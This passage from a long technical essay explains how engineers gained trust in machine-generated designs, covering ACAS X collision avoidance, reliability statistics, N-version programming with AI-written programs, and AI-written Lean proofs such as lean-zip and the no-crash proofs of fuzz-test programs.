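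The two remedies would lead to different rules, however. If thorough checks are enough, a company could accept a design that nobody can explain, as NASA did with the antenna. If the company also needs an explanation, it couldn't accept Sengupta's wireless chips until somebody explained their design, even though they had performed well in measurements. Lee and colleagues ask for both and don't say what a company should do when it has only the checks.

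Reviewers also need to check explanations of a design, because an AI agent could write a convincing summary that is wrong about how the design works. They can test a summary by using it to make a prediction. If it says that a group of cells does nothing, they can switch those cells off and see whether the output changes, much as Thompson did. A summary of his circuit based only on the wiring diagram would have failed this test, because it would have said that some cells did nothing when they in fact affected the output.

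## ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system computed by machine

Aviation regulators have already accepted a design that no reviewer could read in full. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and advises them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It chooses its advice by looking up numbers in a table that a computer calculated.

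### The rules it replaces

Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system, which since the 1990s has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). People wrote its rules. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths forward in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close, it works out whether a climb or a descent would leave more room, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. Many further rules deal with noisy sensors, slow pilots and changes of advice.

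Those rules became very hard to change, because an adjustment for one kind of encounter could affect others. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one update with only a few changes took nearly six years. More than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts came during normal operations, such as two aircraft passing 500 ft apart vertically with their pilots in visual contact.

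TCAS also relied on assumptions about pilots. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, it told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the advice to the second crew, which was following TCAS, would have prevented the collision, but the system's rules did not allow that.

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011), a report for the FAA from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, set out a different method. Engineers would write down what they wanted and how aircraft move, and a computer would work out the advice.

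### How the computer fills in the table

The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which chance partly determines what happens next. Engineers have to supply four things:

- **States:** the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left until the two are too close horizontally, and the advice already in force.
- **Actions:** the pieces of advice the system can give, including none.
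- **A motion model:** the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a delay that varies.
- **Costs:** a large cost for a near collision, and small ones for giving an alert, strengthening it or reversing it.

The computer then looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost in every state. It uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. With *t* steps left, the expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is

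*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = cost of *a* + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*ₜ₋₁(*s*′).

The sum is over every possible next state *s*′, *P* is the probability of reaching *s*′, and *V* is the expected cost of acting optimally from *s*′ onward.

A miniature version has two states, "level" (the aircraft are at the same height) and "apart", and two actions, "wait" and "alert". The penalty is 100 for being level when the aircraft meet and 5 for each alert. If the system waits, level aircraft stay level half the time, and aircraft that are apart become level 4% of the time. If it alerts, level aircraft stay level only 10% of the time, and aircraft that are apart stay apart.

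| Steps left | State | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of alerting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 | Alert |
| 1 | Apart | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Wait |
| 2 | Level | 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 4 = 9.5 | 5 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 4 = 10.1 | Wait |
| 2 | Apart | 0.04 × 15 + 0.96 × 4 = 4.44 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Wait |

The two-step rows use the best results from the one-step rows, 15 and 4. With two steps left, waiting is slightly better even though the aircraft are level, because they may drift apart on their own and a later alert will probably still work.

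The penalties determine how readily the table calls for an alert. If the penalty for an alert is 3 instead of 5, the best action becomes "alert" in three of the four rows. One of those rows is for aircraft that are already apart, where a pilot would consider the alert a nuisance.

In flight, the system cannot measure the state exactly, so once a second it estimates the probability of each state and uses those probabilities to weight the costs of each action. Suppose one step is left and the system estimates from its sensor data a 30% chance that the aircraft are level. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 4 = 17.8, and that of alerting is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8, so the system alerts.

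*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a version of the real problem with up to 10 million states. An ordinary desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes, and the resulting table took up 300 megabytes. Dynamic programming does not have to list the possible flight paths, which outnumber the particles in the universe.

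### Encounter models and the risk ratio

The table is optimal only for the motion model and penalties that the engineers chose. To find out whether it would work in real airspace, they needed realistic encounters, but real near collisions are too rare to supply enough.

They therefore used encounter models, which generate artificial encounters with the same statistics as real traffic. The main American model came from nine months of radar recordings. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) report that it was based on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, while two earlier models had fewer than 2,400 each. One part of such a model samples a starting situation, and another moves the aircraft forward moment by moment. Both parts preserve relationships between variables, such as the fact that higher aircraft tend to fly faster.

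A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

Holland and colleagues simulated millions of encounters and separated near collisions that the system failed to prevent from those it caused:

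| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions not prevented | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Near collisions caused by the advice | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Total risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system on board, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X's own advice would cause about 8 of those 15, in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely.

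These ratios depend on the simulated traffic and pilots. In tests that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a year earlier, TCAS had a risk ratio of about 9% and ACAS X about 5%. TCAS had presumably not improved that much in a year, so the comparison between the two systems is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

### How objections changed the costs

A system with a low risk ratio can still give advice that pilots find unacceptable, so the developers also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters, recorded around 21 busy areas, and examined hundreds of them individually. They went through nine versions of the table in fifteen months because the early ones gave advice that pilots would not have tolerated.

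The worst problem was reversals, in which the system instructs pilots to climb and then descend, or to descend and then climb. The first version issued them nearly five times as often as TCAS did. In one encounter it issued ten in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The developers decided that a reversal was acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred dangerously after the first alert. They raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The last version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

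Another objection concerned advice to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. Crossing is occasionally the safest option, but pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them. The first version gave such advice 54% more often than TCAS, and the last version gave it 53% less often.

The first three versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which make a pilot start a climb or a descent. The developers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. This replaced many of the disruptive alerts with milder ones, such as advice to level off, which the crew often meant to do anyway. The final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS and at least 50% fewer alerts overall. It had to strengthen its advice 6% more often because its initial advice was gentler.

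In all these cases, people objected to something the system did, and the developers changed a cost and ran the optimisation again rather than editing the table entry by entry. Sometimes the table turned out to be right. Charts of its advice had a notch that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, because it showed the system delaying its alert when the two aircraft were at nearly the same height. As in the miniature example, the system waited because it would soon be clearer which aircraft was going to end up above the other.

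Changing the cost function could not fix every problem. An early version gave 38% more alerts than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the motion model did not include such approaches. The developers dealt with this false assumption about the environment by computing a separate table for those runways.

### Flight tests and the standard

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that test crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major series of flights. The flights showed whether the simulations matched reality, which mattered because most of the evidence came from simulations. They also exposed several performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts. They could not measure the risk of a near collision, because the aircraft had to stay safely apart.

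Airline crews then flew with the system on unscripted flights across the United States for nine months. The flights led to changes in the early warnings about nearby traffic and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

Pilots' and controllers' unions sat on the committees that wrote the ACAS X standard, along with regulators, manufacturers and airlines. RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The standard for the airliner version is now DO-385A, and an FAA order sets out how manufacturers should build equipment that complies with it. The system broadcasts a message whenever it advises a manoeuvre, and researchers continue to review it in service by checking these messages for bad advice.

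Manufacturers receive the table ready-made, so they treat it as part of the specification. A manufacturer verifies its equipment by showing that it gives the advice the table calls for, and the short program that looks up the numbers can be traced to requirements as DO-178C expects. Requirements validation has to establish whether that advice is good. A knowledgeable reader might have spotted the flaw in the one-sentence rule about spoilers at Warsaw, but the developers of ACAS X had to run its specification to validate it, because nobody could do so by reading it.

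### The safe regions

Simulation tests a sample of encounters. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out mathematically when a piece of advice is safe, then compared the result with the table. The FAA sponsored the work as part of the system's development.

Take the advice to climb at 1,500 ft per minute. The pilot may climb faster than that, but the slowest permitted response gives a lowest possible path, which curves upwards and then becomes a straight line. The other aircraft is in the safe region if, at every time *t*, at least one of these conditions holds:

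- the horizontal distance between the aircraft is more than 500 ft
- the other aircraft is more than 100 ft below the lowest possible path.

A pilot who climbs faster only moves further from an aircraft below, so following the advice cannot lead to a near collision. The researchers produced machine-checked proofs of this for the various kinds of advice, allowing for slow responses. The proofs do not rely on the table, so they apply to any version of it.

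The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed, that neither aircraft turns, and that the system knows both positions exactly. A follow-up, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), relaxed the limits on the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

The researchers then checked the advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of values on the table's grid, assuming that pilots took three seconds to respond. At 97.7% of these points, either the table's advice was safe or no available advice could be proved safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice fell outside its safe region although some other advice would have been inside.

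In one of these cases, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 ft per second. Another aircraft is 1,200 ft above it and 4,000 ft away, descending at 50 ft per second, and the gap between them is closing at 180 ft per second. They will meet in about 22 seconds. If the pilot simply carries on, the climbing aircraft will by then be more than 1,000 ft above the other. But the table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once rises only another 155 ft or so, while the other aircraft comes down about 1,110 ft, and

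155 − (1,200 − 1,110) = 65 ft,

which is a near collision that the advice has caused.

When the researchers inspected the table, they traced this mainly to a poor estimate of how soon the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to improve. The team also turned counterexamples into simulation tests, and discussing the counterexamples led to other design changes. In 2015, the researchers and developers were considering three ways to build the safe regions into the system. They could add a prohibitive penalty for unproved advice when computing the table, add a similar penalty in flight, or run a final check that would replace unsafe advice.

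Most of the 15 billion points were probably harmless, because the first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore accepted advice that the system could still correct in time. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot manoeuvred. Some of these may also have been safe, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. However, the check covered only points on the grid. In flight, the system blends the values of neighbouring points, which can produce advice that none of those points would give on its own.

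### Automated stress testing

Developers also used adaptive stress testing, in which a program searches for failures. The program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and learns by trial and error which sequence is most likely to end in a near collision. It treats the collision-avoidance system as a black box. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the method was used on prototypes of ACAS X, while the design could still change.

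Emphasising likelihood is useful because almost any system will fail if the other pilot behaves strangely enough. A near collision that needs only ordinary behaviour is a better reason to change the design. But finding no more failures does not prove that none are left, whereas the safe regions cover every case that fits their assumptions.

### What people understood about the table

The developers understood the objectives, because they had chosen the costs, as well as the motion model and the method of calculation. They came to know the system's behaviour well by studying charts and replays. But nobody could explain why a particular entry was 41 and not 43. A person could recalculate any entry from the ones after it, as in the miniature example, but those depend on later ones, so a full explanation would have to include the whole calculation.

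The operational principle of ACAS X is to pick the advice with the lowest expected cost in each state. We therefore know more about it than anyone knew about Thompson's tone detector, where even the physical effect that kept time was unknown. But we lack design comprehension at the level of the individual table entries.

Nearly all the published faults were found by observing the system's behaviour, in simulations, flights or comparisons with the safe regions. Knowledge of the method was more useful afterwards. The developers used it to work out which penalty to raise when the system kept reversing its advice, and why it did badly near parallel runways. Without that knowledge they could still have rejected the first version, but they would have known less about how to improve it.

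### Rules for machine-learned functions

A computer produced the table by solving a problem that engineers had written down, not by learning from examples. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the table because a network takes less memory. Katz and colleagues explain that a verification tool can prove some facts about such a network, for instance that it always advises a climb or something similar when both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below.

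Existing aviation standards do not suit a trained network well, because no single number in it corresponds to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for explanations for two groups in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published as guidance in March 2024. Pilots and other users should get understandable and timely information about how the system arrives at its results. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators need explanations for developing the system and for examining its behaviour afterwards. EASA also recognises that nobody may be able to open the "black box" far enough, in which case it looks for other ways to reduce the risk, such as monitoring the system. It therefore does not require a complete understanding of the design for approval. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is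 now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

The industry's own standard, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, is unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. It covers how to develop a machine-learned function for aircraft or ground equipment and how to show that the function is fit for use. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025 and planned at the time to publish the standard in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

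No one has to explain anything under the standard until it is published. Its main readers will be engineers and the people who certify their work. A separate report on human factors, also in draft with the same target date, may cover more of what pilots need to know. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

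## How much testing it takes to trust a design nobody understands

Engineers can count how often a design fails without knowing how it works. If a neural network or an evolved circuit ran for long enough without failing, its record alone might justify using it. How long it has to run depends on how rarely it is allowed to fail.

### The one-in-a-billion target

The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure, such as one that destroys the aircraft, should happen less than once in a billion flight hours (10^−9 per hour). Large fleets make such a strict target reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure at that rate would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once. An aircraft also has many critical systems,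 and each adds a similar risk.

The figure officially excluded software faults. The predecessors of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, set no numerical limit for software errors because their drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. But a software fault can also destroy an aircraft, so it is worth working out what holding software to the same target would take.

### What failure-free hours show

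Suppose a design fails at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers have to run the design until one with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving:

e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, which gives *t* = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

The reasoning is the same as for the trial with 15 nurses, with hours in place of nurses.

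| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12 days |
| 10^−5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10^−7 | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| 10^−9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then repaired the fault, they would have to restart the test, because the repair might have introduced a new one.

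Testing is enough for the first row and perhaps the second. It also works for some systems that act only in an emergency, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To show that such a system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, engineers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which takes three weeks at one a minute.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center used a target ten times stricter, a 10^−9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one unit would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and the first failure among 10,000 units would take an average of 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For six programs from an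 earlier experiment, just finding the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The faults that remain late in testing are the ones that rarely cause errors. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini asked a slightly different question: given a perfect record so far, how likely is it to continue? If engineers start out knowing nothing about the failure rate, then after *t*₀ hours without failure the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

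*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A design that has survived 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion.

### When the tests differ from use

Computing has become far cheaper since 1993. A company that ran 10,000 copies of its software in simulation, each at 100 times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. The result would be only as good as the simulator, because the calculation holds only if the tests present each situation as often as real use does.

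If the software always fails in a combination of wind and standing water that occurs in one flight hour in a million, its true failure rate is at least 10^−6 per hour, a thousand times the target. It could still pass all 3 billion hours if nobody put that combination into the simulator. No number of landings on dry runways would have exposed the A320's spoiler rule, and running Thompson's tone detector for years at 31°C would not have shown that it became unsteady at 43°C.

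For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini treat reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

### Programs that vote

One way to avoid impossible amounts of testing is to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable parts. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. If each of three versions fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

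3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

If *p* is one in a million and the programs run once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could measure *p* for each version in a few weeks.

Butler and Finelli objected that this argument depends on the versions failing independently. If they don't, the system's chance of failing in any hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100. Engineers also can't establish independence by testing when failure rates are this low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two of them should fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system is hundreds of times worse than calculated, but a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

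In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on programs that fail often enough to study. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides, from radar echoes, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

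Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some students made the same mistake. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way to do this is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is 0 degrees when the other two points are on the same side and 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and students at both universities shared faults.

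Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence predicts that two given versions will fail together on one in a million. In fact they fail together on one in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

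Knight and Leveson limited their claims because they had studied only one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. They concluded that voting may still help, but by less than the theory predicts.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Hiring three teams of programmers was expensive, but AI can write an extra version of a program for almost nothing. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. Using models from several companies, they obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. More than half of the programs never failed in a million tests. The others failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

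Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous if the points lie almost in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting worked well when only one program was wrong, but much less well when programs shared a mistake. In nearly a third of the possible groups, the majority was wrong at least once.

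The newest models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

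*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

By this measure, agreement among three leading models from different companies is worth little more than the opinion of one.

The evidence on whether better models share more errors is mixed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, now old, and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even across companies. But Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. They studied twelve mostly small or older models, so they mainly compared the strong ones with weak ones. Hossain and colleagues likewise found little overlap between the errors of leading models and those of much weaker ones. Adding weak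 models to the vote makes errors more independent but also more frequent, and in Hossain's experiment the mixed group did slightly worse than the three leading models alone.

In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. Their failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. This suggests that voting may help less in very reliable systems, where unusual inputs probably cause most of the remaining failures.

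Adding more models cannot help with a problem that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. There were 17 problems that every model got wrong, more than twice as many as Chen had predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although 17 is a small sample.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that the same overlap weakens the tests an AI system writes for its own program, because the program and the tests may rest on the same misreading of the specification.

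Engineers can still use voting, test the whole system as a single unit, and claim whatever reliability the test supports, but they cannot multiply the versions' failure rates together to reach 10^−9.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Engineers rarely start out knowing nothing about a design. Bayesian statistics lets them combine test results with what they already had reason to believe, and a conservative version assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a design has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If it does have one, nobody knows how often it would fail. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

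(0.9 + 0.1e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*))) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λ*t*₀)),

where the engineers choose whichever λ makes the result lowest. For another *t*₀ hours, the answer is at least 97%, compared with 50% for engineers who started from ignorance. However long the design stays in use, the figure never falls below 90%, which is roughly what the one-in-a-billion target gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Well-founded confidence that a design has no such faults could therefore replace billions of hours of testing.

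The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini warn that prior beliefs need a scientific basis. In one of their examples, engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000, so they need to be nearly that confident before testing starts.

Some sources of confidence don't require anyone to understand the design. A machine-checked proof holds whether or not anybody can follow the design. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such case at the time. Past service can also provide confidence. If a flight computer has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure, that supports a catastrophic failure rate below 3 × 10^−8 per hour for the same computer in the same conditions. But this evidence isn't available when somebody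 first has to decide whether to accept the computer.

The record of the method that produced a design is harder to use. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, and engineers knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Ten successes out of ten give 92%. An AI system could raise *n* by producing thousands of designs, but a design counts as a success only if somebody knows that it met its target. For a target of 10^−9, that takes 3 billion hours of testing per design. The new design also has to resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. An engineer who understands both designs can argue that their differences do not matter. That argument is much weaker without the understanding, unless something like equivalence checking can replace it.

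Trust based on simplicity depends most directly on understanding the design. Engineers trust a simple design, or a small change to a proven one, because they can see how each part affects the others. They lose this source of confidence when a search rearranges everything at once.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by requiring less reliability from the design. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety mechanism. Under such a rule, a machine-generated design that nobody understands could qualify through testing alone, as long as the other mechanism was simple enough for people to understand. This suits a reactor, which can shut down, or a hospital door, which can stop moving. It is harder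 to do for an airliner's flight controls, because they have to keep working until the aircraft has landed.

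## AI-written proofs about working software

A program that reads a file of even a few hundred bytes has more possible inputs than anyone could test. A proof can cover all of them, but until recently proofs about software took so much work that few projects attempted them. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) recalls that the engineers of seL4, an operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. In 2026, AI agents began to produce such proofs in weeks, but the proofs were too long for anyone to read.

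### How a proof checker works

Suppose the hospital door's controller keeps a countdown, *c*. Once a second it reads the sensor. If the sensor detects someone, the controller sets *c* to 5. Otherwise it lowers *c* by 1, unless *c* is already 0. The door starts to close only when *c* is 0. The engineers want to prove that the door never starts to close sooner than five readings after the sensor last detected anyone.

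Let *k* be the number of readings since the last detection. The engineers show that after every reading

*c* ≥ 5 − *k*.

There are two cases:

- If the sensor detects someone, *k* is 0 and *c* is 5, so the inequality holds.
- If it detects nobody, *k* goes up by 1 and *c* goes down by at most 1. If the inequality held before the reading, it still holds.

Therefore, *k* must be at least 5 when *c* is 0. These two cases cover every possible sequence of readings, however long the door runs, while the technician's timings covered only a hundred openings.

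The engineers write the program, the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq so that a computer can check the argument. The proof checker, or kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules, regardless of who wrote the steps. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a language model can therefore write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it.

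For the same reason, people don't have to read the proof. Langley explains that once the statement is correct, in theory it only matters that a proof exists. In practice, engineers have to repair a proof when the code changes, which is easier if the proof is well organised. A very complicated proof can also make the checker run out of memory.

People do have to examine the statement and the trusted base. The proof about the door, for example, depends on the controller's clock. If the clock runs fast, five readings may take only four seconds. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warns of a less obvious risk in the part of Lean that translates an engineer's text into the kernel's language. A fault there might lead the kernel to check a valid proof of the wrong statement, though it could not make a false statement provable.

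In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that no checker can establish whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want. The first question belongs to verification, because a proof about an inaccurate model does not show that the program itself meets its specification. The second belongs to requirements validation.

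### lean-zip, a compression program

The software library zlib compresses data and restores it. By April 2026, ten AI agents had written a new implementation of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing it at any setting and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original:

decompress(compress(data, setting)) = data.

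Any programmer can read that statement in a minute, but it does not require compression to make data smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not damaged or malicious files. The agents proved other theorems about the compression format and its checksum, but none about the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives.

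The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip that April. Its writer gave the code to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after removing the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it thought the code was perfect. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for failures. The fuzzers ran lean-zip 105.8 million times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors (reads or writes outside the memory reserved for the program) in the verified code. Claude and the fuzzers did find two faults outside that code.

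One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. Its largest possible number is 2^64 − 1, after which it starts again from 0, like a car's odometer. A ZIP file only 156 bytes long can claim to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes of compressed data. The runtime then calculates

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23.

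It reserves 23 bytes and starts copying the file into them with no effective limit, so the data can overflow into memory that holds something else. Attackers often exploit such overflows. This one affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was awaiting approval.

The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the overflow did not contradict any theorem about lean-zip. In Jackson's terms, an environment assumption was false, because lean-zip relied on the runtime to reserve as much memory as lean-zip requested. For Lean's maintainers, the same overflow was an ordinary verification fault, since their function did not do what it was supposed to do.

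The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader. If a file's stated size is several exabytes, the reader tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. The standard unzip program first checks the stated size against the actual size of the file. This was a fault of requirements validation. People who use a compression library open archives from strangers, so they need it to handle a bad one without crashing. Nobody had turned that need into a statement to prove, so more work on the existing theorems would not have exposed the fault.

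The absence of memory errors benefits users, but it is only weak evidence about the theorems, because Lean prevents most such errors in any program written in it. The location of the two faults is more informative. According to the blog post, researchers saw a similar pattern in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found no faults in the parts its developers had proved correct, but found some in the unproved part that reads the programmer's code.

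### 239 tests turned into theorems

AI wrote both lean-zip and the proofs, so nobody may have understood the program in detail. Humans wrote most of the software people rely on, much of it in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, to prove properties of such software without rewriting it.

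The project began with tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source libraries, using small test programs that each pass arbitrary bytes to some part of a library. A fuzzer can try only as many inputs as it has time for. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into formal statements about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the following for 239 test programs from 123 libraries:

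For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a check that programmers leave in their code, such as "this list is not empty". The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs hold under these conditions:

- The program runs on a RISC-V processor, and the processor and Linux behave as the formal model describes.
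- The program has a single thread, which means that it does one thing at a time.
- The program file contains all the library code it needs and does not load any when it starts.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory.

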